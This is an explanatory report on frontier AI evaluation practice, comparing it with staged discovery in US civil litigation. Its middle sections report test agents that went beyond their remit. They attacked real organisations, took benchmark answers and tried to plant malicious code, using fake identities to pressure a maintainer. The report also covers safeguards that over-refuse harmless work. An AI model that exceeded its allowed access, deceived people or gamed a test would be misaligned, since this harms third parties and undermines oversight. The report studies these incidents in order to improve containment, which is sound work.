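In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, released three months earlier, Anthropic judged that the model didn't cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

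In 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold and applied the stronger safeguards. In 2026, it was again unsure, by its own account, about another model, but decided that the model was below the threshold. The situations differ in that Anthropic never claimed that Opus 4 was below ASL-3. But the 2025 policy required Anthropic to make a convincing case that a model was below a threshold or treat it as having crossed the threshold, and a case that Anthropic itself called unclear might not have been enough.

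Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with both automated evaluations and exercises involving people, and again concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion and emphasises that the conclusion depends on labour-intensive evaluations. As far as MCNAIR knows, Anthropic's newest automated test for the CB-2 threshold was an RNA design task that first appeared in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card in May 2026. If so, Anthropic has since released several stronger models without adding an inexpensive screen for that threshold.

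CB-1, by contrast, no longer seems to need much argument. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections. Once the safeguards exist, applying them to another model is probably easier than proving that it doesn't need them, and evaluators can then spend their time on CB-2.

### The case for applying safeguards first

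Developers applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex before anyone knew whether the models needed them. One reason for this order is that the decisive tests are slow compared with the pace of releases. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and still left open whether AI gave novices a moderate advantage. If OpenAI had begun a trial of that length when it released ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 would have been out before the trial ended. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology too, again without definitive evidence.

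Anthropic had suspected since Sonnet 3.7 that a coming model would need ASL-3 protections, and it said it started early so that it could develop and refine them before they were essential. The protections included classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and more than 100 security controls. Some of these controls limit how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because model weights are large, the limit slows a theft and gives staff more time to notice it.

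In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, called OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent a model for other developers because OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence.

Safeguards can also restrict a model that was never dangerous. OpenAI tuned the monitors for ChatGPT agent to catch as much dangerous material as possible and acknowledged that they would sometimes block safe uses. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35% of the content the final monitor flagged was acceptable. The red teamers reported 25 cases in which the system was too cautious about harmless biology.

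The error rate is much lower for ordinary requests, but there are far more of them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol responded correctly to 99% of safe biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones. If one biology request in 10,000 were high-risk and real requests resembled the test, Sol would refuse about 150 harmless requests for each dangerous one it stopped. Most people could rephrase their request, but a vaccine researcher whose work resembles weapons research would have more trouble.

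Cyber safeguards can interfere with a wider range of work, because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sends high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 and expects this to affect very few requests. The safeguards for Astra were stricter, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), they may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a flagged task running through OpenAI's API stops.

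Developers can reduce these drawbacks by exempting people they trust. OpenAI runs access programmes for vetted biologists and security professionals, and Anthropic lets some users work without the ASL-3 classifiers. But the exemptions have to be narrow, because an attacker who obtained one would face much weaker safeguards.

Precaution is less helpful if the safeguards don't work well. SecureBio reports that the best systems refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. Sol refused 66%, a large gap for a model whose maker relied on such protections. The final monitor for ChatGPT agent missed about 16% of the dangerous material in its difficult test set. A developer that doesn't determine whether a model is dangerous therefore still has to test how often the safeguards fail.

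A precaution may also become permanent without anyone finding out whether it was necessary. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4, but in a later account it still said they were there because it could not rule out the risk. OpenAI carried the High classification in biology from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5 and then to GPT-5.3-Codex. Keeping the classification is understandable, since newer models are usually more capable, but it leaves the developer with little reason to check whether they need the safeguards. People outside the company would still benefit from knowing, because the safeguards may fail or another developer may release a similar model without them.

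### The case for testing further

Further tests of Astra could change whether OpenAI placed it under more demanding controls. OpenAI already had High safeguards in place. Treating the model as Critical meant stricter controls during development as well as after release, so it was worth taking a few weeks to find out whether Astra belonged in that category. The tests also showed which abilities most needed restricting. A developer that knows its model can break out of a hardened browser can limit that kind of work and leave more of the model's other uses unrestricted.

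OpenAI also restricted its own work on Astra while it ran these tests. Combining testing with restraint is probably the best approach when a model might be dangerous even to test, but it requires more of the developer than either alone, including a willingness to delay.

A developer that adopts one level's safeguards as a precaution still has to test whether the model needs the next level's. Anthropic could release Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without proving that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but only because it had ruled out ASL-4. Precautionary safeguards postpone a difficult test, but as models approach the higher threshold, as Mythos 5 did, a developer eventually needs either a reliable way to rule out the next level or the safeguards for it.

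Applying safeguards first was the better choice for known biological weapons in 2025, because the classifiers were narrow, Anthropic expected only a moderate increase in computing costs, and a missed danger could have killed a great many people. The case for safeguards first is weaker in cybersecurity, where restrictions can stop defenders from fixing the flaws that attackers would use. A few weeks of extra testing there may avoid much longer restrictions on useful work.

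### How far system cards can be trusted

All four cases depend largely on what the developers chose to publish about themselves. Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results for weapons tests secret, though it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. OpenAI publishes a summary of its internal reports on safeguards and leaves out details that might help an attacker. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents most readers from checking the conclusions. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, an outside critique, argues that if OpenAI claimed to have the required security controls, the claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

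The published scores can also differ from those used to make the decision. Anthropic's executives saw the highest score from any snapshot of Opus 4, while the system card mostly gives results for the final model. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not necessarily in its charts. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or partly avoided 30%, which made it look weaker than it was. Both practices make the internal decision more cautious, but they also prevent readers from reproducing it from the public figures.

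Developers rarely describe tests they considered and decided not to run, but there are a few exceptions. Anthropic stated that it ran no chemical tests of its own on Opus 4 because it prioritized biology, and that it relied on government institutes for chemical risks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration handled the nuclear tests and gave Anthropic only high-level results. OpenAI disclosed that it ran only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges because of technical problems. Such disclosures show where a capability could have gone unnoticed, and they would be more useful if developers made them routinely.

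The reported testing times are also incomplete. The cards give hours or days for many of the exercises involving people, but seldom for automated testing, analysis or internal debate. Anthropic's three days of red teaming were only a small part of its work on Opus 4. The 25-day figure for Astra is based on the dates of two announcements, and OpenAI had begun testing before the first one.

Outside evaluators provide a partial check. SecureBio published Sol's refusal rate under its own name, and Irregular's results made GPT-5.3-Codex look less impressive than OpenAI's benchmarks did. But both depended on OpenAI for early access, and Irregular's figures for GPT-5.3-Codex appeared in OpenAI's own card. MCNAIR's review used public evidence, which made it more independent but limited what it could check.

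These cases are a biased sample because they are models that came close enough to a threshold to attract attention. Sonnet 4 is the closest example here to a model that a developer cleared. That decision may have been correct, but if it was wrong, the system card would not show it.

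## What incidents and use after release added to the scope

Evaluators can't report a danger in a system card if nobody has looked for it. Some of these dangers were discovered by accident during testing, and others through what people did with models after release. In the summer of 2026, models under test at several organisations attacked real computers or tried to deceive real people. Evaluators then had to consider the harm that the tests themselves could cause.

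### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed the first of these cases in July 2026. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model compromised systems at Hugging Face during an internal cyber evaluation and, according to The Indian Express, retrieved answers to a benchmark.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three more incidents, which it found by reviewing over 141,000 cyber evaluation runs. In these incidents, its models reached the internet from an outside evaluator's environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments.

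On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described a similar mistake at Irregular. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. A fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real site. At the time of that report, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

The UK institute's case was different because the institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting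 real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

A stronger sandbox might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and a configuration check might have prevented the one at Irregular. Neither would have been enough at AISI, where the agents misused access they already had and didn't try to break out.

### What the incidents measured

Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 runs are a rate of about one in 47,000, while AISI's ten in 122 are about one in 12. At Anthropic's rate, the 122 runs of AISI's challenge would have had a 0.3% chance of producing at least one incident.

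The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only successful intrusions while AISI also counted failed attempts, and the models, tasks and access differed. But the gap shows that we can learn little about one risky configuration from an average over a large archive of tests.

At AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, as did one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. The rule of three doesn't apply to those 44 clean runs, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. Evaluators who run many agents at once therefore also have to consider what the agents can leave for one another.

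The incidents also concern what models are inclined to do, which capability tests don't usually measure. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI considers the deception a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its remit, but in others, the agent exceeded its remit even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI can't say how likely this behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real.

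Most cyber threat models start with a malicious person. These incidents suggest another threat model, in which a capable agent with privileged access does harm while carrying out a legitimate task.

AISI has since turned the incident into a planned test. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Evaluators can repeat a simulation with each new model, and nobody outside the test has to catch the malicious code. On 23 October, AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

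### Pauses and a phased return

AISI stopped the related evaluations within about an hour of detecting the problem and then paused its highest-risk cyber work. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished a first phase of security improvements and could resume most evaluation activity. It had made three changes:

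- **Internet access:** Evaluators must now justify it for each evaluation, and finer controls limit what agents can reach.
- **Monitoring:** New systems watch evaluations as they run. In July, general security monitoring had noticed unusual traffic only after the agents had acted.
- **Test design:** Evaluators assume that a capable model may exceed its remit and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended solution works.

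Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its own. Reuters reported that Anthropic had resumed the outside tests by 31 August. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* adds that Anthropic imposed new requirements on organisations running high-risk tests. Anthropic concluded that the incidents had exposed weaknesses in the models' alignment as well as in security.

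OpenAI announced a review of its arrangements with outside testers. The review would cover how to identify higher-risk evaluations, agree on their scope, and decide whether to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover when to stop a test and whom to notify if something went wrong. The announcement isn't evidence that the arrangements improved.

UK testers faced a separate obstacle that autumn in getting access to new models. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from them pending a US review, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

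### Containment as a condition for the next stage

Realistic tests reveal more but also give a model more opportunities to do harm. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access may let models exceed their boundaries, but argues that some evaluations need it because real attackers use the internet. Without internet access, a test may understate what an attacker could do with the model.

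AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The same mistake is easy to make in any staged plan. A high score on short hacking tasks is a reason to give the model a more realistic test, but it also means that test is more dangerous. Before moving on, evaluators therefore also need evidence that the next environment can contain a model at least as capable as the score suggests.

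In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. AISI has also used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. But an escape test wouldn't have predicted the July incident, in which the agents stayed inside the sandbox and used the internet connection they had been given. Evaluators also need to test what a model does with permitted access, preferably against simulated people and services first.

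Instructions to the model are a weak form of containment. According to Irregular, models mainly believed they were in simulated environments when they were acting on real systems. Telling a model to attack only simulated targets might not help if it mistakes the real world for a test. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will recognise a test and behave unusually well.

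*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends a threat model for the test itself, covering how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends limiting permissions, using credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns.

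Neither government has tied its advice to particular stages of testing, but together their recommendations suggest a sequence like this:

| Test | Who could be harmed if containment fails | What evaluators need first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with no tools | Almost nobody | Ordinary security |
| Agent task in an isolated sandbox | The evaluators, and others if the isolation fails | Proof that the isolation works and the task has a permitted solution |
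| Simulated network with limited internet access | People using the services the agent can reach | A reason for the access, short-lived credentials, live monitoring and a rehearsed shutdown |
| The same test with open internet access and safeguards off | Potentially anyone online | All of the above, and evidence that the monitoring can block harmful actions in time |

If evaluators can't meet the condition for the next row, they can improve containment, or run a less realistic test and report the result as a lower bound. The developer can also apply stronger safeguards without waiting for the result. Evaluators can't treat the missing test as evidence that the model is safe.

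These conditions will make some tests slower and may exclude small research groups that can't afford secure facilities. Concentrating the work in a few well-equipped organisations is also risky, because one faulty environment can then affect several developers. OpenAI says the environment at Irregular produced related incidents involving other companies' models.

Developers also can't impose conditions on everyone who tests their models. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that Kimi K3 reached GitHub through a leak in its sandbox. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power can test it without asking its developer.

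### Testing before internal use

On 12 October, AISI argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. AISI wants to help the industry establish good practice that could later inform technical standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

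AISI's argument matters because developers use their models long before the public does. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. If a full assessment takes two weeks, Anthropic would have had to either delay internal use by two weeks or let staff use the model for that long without a result.

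The tests also need to change. Before a release, evaluators mainly ask what a member of the public could do with the model. Inside the company, an agent may have access to source code, research systems and staff credentials, perhaps without the filters that a public version would have. Evaluators therefore need to give the model the permissions it would have there and test whether it stays within its task. They also need to test whether the company's monitoring would detect it if it didn't. AISI has started on both, by testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research and by red teaming the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

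Internal use has no clear starting date. Researchers run a model to train and debug it, and an evaluation is also an early use. A workable rule would be to test before each increase in the model's access or autonomy: before it runs code, connects to company systems, or works without someone approving each step. This would split OpenAI's progression, from research environments to employees to release, into smaller steps. Developers would also have to repeat the cheaper tests as the model changes during development.

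An AI agent can do harm before there is a finished model to evaluate, because developers often train agents by having them practise tasks with real tools. OpenAI accepts that it has to improve security where it develops models as well as where it tests them. Laws in California and New York require developers to plan for risks from internal use, and the EU's Code requires the same of companies that sign it. But these plans don't have to include a test before internal use begins.

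### When misuse reopens a threat model

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its coding agent, to target about 30 organisations. The attackers, a group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

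A threat model that covers only skills attackers lack would underrate this case, because a state-sponsored group presumably already has skilled hackers. The AI model mostly saved them labour. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. OpenAI's cyber threat model already included larger-scale attacks, but a capture-the-flag score doesn't measure how much human time an attack still needs. Evaluators could measure this by comparing how long skilled operators take per target with and without the AI model.

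Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up information, so the attackers had to check its work. Evaluators therefore have reason to repeat the test with later models, which might make fewer such errors and need less supervision even if they score no higher on short hacking tasks. The attackers also hid their purpose by breaking the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, so evaluators should test whether safeguards can recognise an attack from a series of requests.

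Misuse reports are a poor measure of uplift because they have no control group. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the attackers would have broken into without Claude. Reports also miss attacks that nobody detects, and the attackers who get caught may be less careful than those who don't. A developer can monitor its own service, but not an open-weight model running on an attacker's computers.

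Some reports contain too little detail to guide testing. In December 2026, Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. These attacks are a reason to investigate, but evaluators would need to know which steps the AI made easier before they could update a threat model.

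The UK government plans to require reporting of serious incidents and near misses through amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Including near misses is important because the worst attempts in AISI's incident all failed. But organisations can report only what they notice. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old runs, and AISI is now auditing its own past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

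Users can also undo a safeguard after release, even if it worked in testing. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that fine-tuning could sometimes reverse this. An evaluation of such a model therefore has to include the changes users could make. Waiting for misuse would be especially risky in biology, because the first successful attack could kill thousands of people and there may be no earlier attempts to learn from.

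## How civil litigation stages discovery, and what carries over

In a US civil lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant information before trial, a stage known as discovery. A large company may hold millions of emails, and searching them all could cost more than the lawsuit is worth. Judges therefore often limit the first search and allow a wider one only if there is a good reason. When a screening test suggests that a model might be dangerous, evaluators must similarly decide how far to take an expensive investigation before they know what it will find.

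### People, dates and search terms

The parties usually narrow a search by choosing custodians (the people whose files the company will search), a date range, and search terms. Reviewers or software then go through the documents that match. The company hands over the "responsive" ones, meaning those the other side asked for, but can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025) describes how a court set these limits in the litigation over adolescents' addiction to social media. The plaintiffs wanted the files of YouTube's former chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, and her successor, Neal Mohan. YouTube objected that the two sets would overlap. The court included both but limited the search of Mohan's files to documents from 2023, the year he took over, or later. For Facebook, it set a different start date for each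 feature, such as 2006 for the news feed and 2009 for the "Like" button.

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the parties to meet early in the case and propose a discovery plan. According to Zapproved's *What Is Proportionality*, the plan must cover the subjects of discovery, when it should finish, and whether to conduct it "in phases" or focus it on particular issues. For example, the parties might first look for evidence that a contract existed, and search for evidence of financial losses only if there was one.

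Under the same rule, discovery must be relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case". The current wording, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 26*, took effect in December 2015. Courts must consider six factors:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the relevant information, compared with the other's
- the parties' resources
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues
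- whether the burden or expense of the discovery outweighs its likely benefit.

The rule doesn't specify how much weight each factor should get. Commenters complained during the drafting that several of these phrases were ambiguous (Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies, *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality*, 2015).

Rule 26 also limits searches of electronic sources that are "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost". A party can decline to search such a source if it identifies the source to the other side. If the other side objects, the party has to prove the burden or cost. The court can still order the search for good cause and attach conditions. This provision dates from 2006, so the judges in two earlier disputes over backup tapes had to work out their own approach.

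### The test run in McPeek v. Ashcroft

Organisations kept backup tapes so they could rebuild their systems after a crash. Each tape held a copy of whatever was on a server at one moment, including emails that users later deleted. But the tapes weren't organised by subject, and nobody could read one without first restoring it to a working computer.

In *McPeek v. Ashcroft*, Facciola (2001) had to decide whether the US Justice Department should search its tapes for evidence in a lawsuit by an employee, Steven McPeek. McPeek claimed that colleagues had retaliated against him after he accused a former boss of sexual harassment. The department had already searched its ordinary files. It estimated that restoring the email from a single tape would take eight hours and cost at least $744, not including the time needed to read the email.

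Facciola, a magistrate judge, saw problems with making either side pay for everything. If the department paid, McPeek's lawyers would have no reason not to ask for every tape. Plaintiffs could also use the expense to force a settlement, since a company would rather pay $100,000 to end a lawsuit than $300,000 to restore tapes. But if McPeek paid, he would be charged for a search that would have been free to him had the records been on paper. Facciola compromised by reasoning that the more likely a tape was to contain relevant information, the fairer it was to make the department search it at its own expense.

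Nobody knew how likely that was, so he ordered a "test run". The department had to restore one supervisor's email for the year beginning 1 July 1998. McPeek's lawyer had sent a letter complaining of retaliation on 2 July, so that year was a sensible place to look for any further retaliation. The department had to report under oath what it had found and how much time and money it had spent. Both sides could then argue about whether to search further.

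McPeek thought the emails from the first search justified a second, while the department thought they only duplicated what he already had. In his 2003 *Memorandum Opinion*, Judge Facciola compared the dates of the available tapes with the dates of the alleged retaliation, reasoning that people mostly write about events around the time they happen. The opinion doesn't settle who was right about the emails or give the number of relevant ones.

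The department had listed 19 tapes for four officials. The judge ordered it to search one of them, dated 31 January 2000, shortly after a supervisor had taken away McPeek's responsibilities. He refused to order a search of 15 others. He postponed his decision on the remaining three, all for one official, because the department had dated two of them only by month.

The judge seems overconfident in at least one refusal. On 19 May 1998, McPeek asked his supervisor to support an upgrade of his job, and the supervisor's latest tape was from 6 May. The judge thought it inconceivable that the supervisor had written anything relevant before the request, but managers sometimes discuss an employee's prospects before the employee raises the subject.

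### Five tapes in Zubulake v. UBS Warburg

Laura Zubulake, who sold Asian equities at UBS, sued the bank for sex discrimination and retaliation. UBS gave her about 100 pages of emails and insisted that this was everything, although it hadn't searched its backup tapes. Zubulake had about 450 pages of relevant email, so UBS had clearly missed some. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, Scheindlin (2003) ruled that she was entitled to the missing emails. The judge still had to decide who should pay to restore 94 tapes. UBS expected the restoration to cost about $175,000, not including its lawyers' time to review the emails.

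Courts using an earlier test for such disputes had always made the plaintiff pay, largely because they assumed the tapes were unlikely to contain much. Scheindlin objected that plaintiffs can rarely prove what is on a tape before someone restores it. She ordered UBS to restore five tapes of Zubulake's choice at its own expense and report the results.

Zubulake chose her supervisor's email from May to September 2001. During those months she had filed a discrimination complaint, and UBS fired her soon afterwards. The five tapes produced the following:

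| Emails | Number |
|---|---|
| Restored | 8,344 (6,203 without duplicates) |
| Containing "Laura", "Zubulake" or "LZ" | 1,541 (1,075 without duplicates) |
| Responsive, according to UBS | About 600 |
| Highly relevant, according to Zubulake | 68 |
| Direct evidence of sex discrimination among those 68 | 0 |

The 68 emails still helped Zubulake's case. In one, her supervisor told another employee how to word a complaint about her, although he had testified that he hadn't solicited the complaint. He hadn't kept the email, which survived only on the backup tape.

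UBS spent $11,525 to restore and search the five tapes, and another $7,479 for lawyers and paralegals to review the emails. It had meanwhile found that only 77 tapes contained relevant data, so 72 remained. At the same rate per tape, these would cost about $166,000 to restore and search, and $108,000 to review.

In a second opinion that summer, Scheindlin made UBS pay 75% of the restoration and search costs and all of the review costs. Zubulake's share would be about $41,500, or 15% of the total including review. The sample had turned up relevant emails that existed nowhere else, but it was still speculative whether the remaining tapes contained direct evidence of discrimination. The expense was reasonable for a claim of this size. Zubulake put her potential damages at $15 million or more and UBS put them at no more than about $1.3 million, so restoring and searching the tapes would cost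 about 1% of her figure or 13% of the bank's.

Zubulake had picked the tapes on which she expected to find the most, so the 68 emails probably weren't reasonably representative of all 77 tapes, although the judge presumed they were. Restoring and searching the sample cost about $19 per responsive email. If the other tapes had a tenth as many responsive emails per tape, each email would cost about $190 to find. The sample was a better guide to the cost per tape, since restoring a tape takes about the same work whatever is on it.

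Other courts adopted this approach. In 2004, a federal court in Wisconsin had a company restore five tapes chosen by the plaintiff, according to K&L Gates' *Hagemeyer N. Am., Inc. v. Gateway Data Sci. Corp*. Both sides then had to address whether the burden of restoring the rest was proportionate to the likely benefit.

### When courts refuse to widen a search

A July 2026 court order shows what a party needs before it can demand more in discovery. LinkedIn Premium subscribers had accused the company of monopolising a market. According to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026), LinkedIn planned to apply 25 search strings to the files of 19 custodians, then use a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, to decide which of the matching documents were responsive. The plaintiffs asked the court to make LinkedIn run the tool on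 all the files without filtering them first, and disclose measures of the tool's accuracy.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests. She found that the plaintiffs "did not argue or show that LinkedIn's 25 search strings were deficient" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026); they had objected to filtering in general. If they thought the strings were too narrow, they could ask for broader ones, and she told the parties to discuss this within 21 days. Running the tool on everything would also have been a substantial burden, since two custodians' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes.

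To obtain the accuracy figures, the plaintiffs needed to show a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn produced, rather than "mere speculation" that something was missing. They pointed only to the size of the document set (204,444 documents), and the judge didn't consider that enough. Sidley (2024) reports that another magistrate judge had already described this requirement as the general approach to machine-assisted review.

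Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) endorses the ruling, arguing that a generative AI tool is just another prediction engine in a familiar process. But ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only LinkedIn has the data needed to measure how many responsive documents the tool misses. The plaintiffs would have to find a gap another way, such as by comparing LinkedIn's documents with those from another source. Zubulake could do this because she had copies of emails that UBS hadn't produced.

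The plaintiffs might have obtained the figures by agreement. In another case, James v. Cerebras, the parties agreed to share almost exactly the same information, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate*. The protocol in the LinkedIn case, however, required a party only to disclose that it would use such technology to filter out documents.

The LinkedIn plaintiffs asked to question 27 witnesses under oath, though the usual limit is ten. EDRM's *Ten depositions are too few for this case* (2026) reports that the court allowed 15 and left room for more if the plaintiffs could show why they needed each additional witness.

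Courts may also refuse a request because it comes too late. Favro's *AI Copyright Cases Spotlight Key Discovery Practice Issues* describes a lawsuit over Google's use of copyrighted works to train AI. The plaintiffs tried to add six custodians 18 days before discovery closed, which would have increased the number of custodians by about a quarter. The judge refused, partly because the plaintiffs had known about these people for months. In a similar case against Databricks, the court rejected a late request for a custodian who might have had unique documents. But it ordered the defendants to produce certain licensing agreements and answer nine more written questions, so a late request can still succeed if it is narrow enough.

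### What carries over to model testing

Courts and evaluators both must decide whether an inexpensive first search justifies a more expensive one. Five litigation practices are useful in model testing, even though a model, unlike a fixed archive, can produce new behaviour.

| Practice | Example from litigation | Decision in model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Start where evidence is likeliest | Zubulake chose her supervisor's email from the months around her complaint | A new model is much better at searching the literature, so evaluators begin with virology questions that require a literature search |
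| Sample before a large expense | UBS restored 5 tapes before the other 72 | Evaluators pay for 10 full-length runs on a simulated network before deciding whether to pay for 300 |
| Record reasons for widening | The judge in McPeek explained his decision on each official's tapes | Before hiring virologists for red teaming, a developer records which result prompted it and what finding would change the model's classification |
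| Agree a protocol early | The parties in James v. Cerebras agreed to share accuracy figures | Before testing starts, a developer and an outside evaluator agree that the evaluator will get a low-refusal version and full transcripts |
| Weigh burden against likely benefit | The judge in Zubulake compared the cost of restoration with the value of the claim | A developer pays for two more weeks of expert cyber testing because the result will determine whether the model needs stricter controls |

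Where evaluators start affects what they find. SecureBio would have missed ChatGPT agent's improvement over o3 without the questions that depended on a literature search. But a test aimed at a model's strengths can't show how well the model does in general, just as Zubulake's five tapes couldn't show how many relevant emails were on the other 72.

A small first sample can help evaluators decide whether to run a larger one. On the UK institute's 32-step network, at about $85 a run, ten runs would cost $850 and 300 would cost $25,500. The first ten would show whether the harness works and how far the model gets. A single success would show that the model can complete the attack, and the other 290 runs would mainly measure how reliably it does so. Ten failures alone wouldn't show that the model can't complete the attack. If it gets stuck at the same early step every time, a better tool may help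 more than further attempts. If it fails at various late steps, the larger set is probably worth the money.

The judge in McPeek set no standard for the test run, and each side then interpreted the results in its own favour. A developer and an outside evaluator could do the same if a model completes 20 of the 32 steps. They could instead agree beforehand that any run past step 16, for example, will lead to the full set of 300.

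Developers could also record the tests they decide not to run. The judge in McPeek explained why he refused to order searches of some tapes, so readers can see which tapes nobody searched and question his reasons, as with the tape from 6 May 1998. A short entry in a system card could name the rejected test, its estimated cost and the reason for rejecting it.

The reason for widening a test should be as specific as possible. A general worry that better prompts might exist applies to every model, so it doesn't help evaluators decide which ones to test more widely. A much better reason is a transcript in which the model ran out of tokens partway through an attack that was working. Another is a public result that beats the developer's own score, which is similar to Zubulake's 450 pages. But a developer shouldn't require such evidence before widening a test, since there may be no evidence of an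 ability that nobody has tested.

The protocol should list what access an outside evaluator will get, because an evaluator promised only "access to the model" may discover too late that this doesn't include a low-refusal version or the model's written reasoning. It should also say how the evaluator can ask for more. Borrowing from the order on LinkedIn's witnesses, the two sides might agree on 15 days of expert red teaming, with extra days for any particular weakness the evaluator can identify. Evaluators should raise such weaknesses promptly, so there is time to examine them before release, but a serious danger deserves attention however late someone reports it.

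Most of the six factors for weighing the burden of discovery under Rule 26 have a counterpart in model testing. The importance of the issues and the amount in dispute correspond to the severity of the possible harm. The parties' relative access to information also has a counterpart, because outsiders often depend on the developer for non-public versions of the model. That is a reason for the developer to do more of the work. The importance of the discovery in resolving the issues corresponds to whether a test could change what the developer does.

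Suppose a laboratory trial costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of revealing a dangerous capability that the developer would otherwise miss. If releasing the model without the right safeguards would cause $200 million in expected damage, the trial prevents $10 million in expected damage and is worth its cost. If the developer will apply those safeguards anyway, it needs another reason to pay for the trial, such as checking whether the safeguards could later be removed.

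## Where the discovery comparison fails

After searching an archive, a company can sample the documents it set aside as irrelevant and estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Evaluators have no equivalent check, because nobody can draw a sample from everything a model might do. Litigation practices that carry over therefore help evaluators decide where to look and when to pay for more testing, but they are much less useful for ruling out a capability.

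### The elusion test

Lawyers who review documents with software usually end up with a large pile that nobody has read, because the software scored those documents as unlikely to matter. In an elusion test, they draw a random sample from the pile and read it. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as

elusion = FN ÷ (FN + TN)

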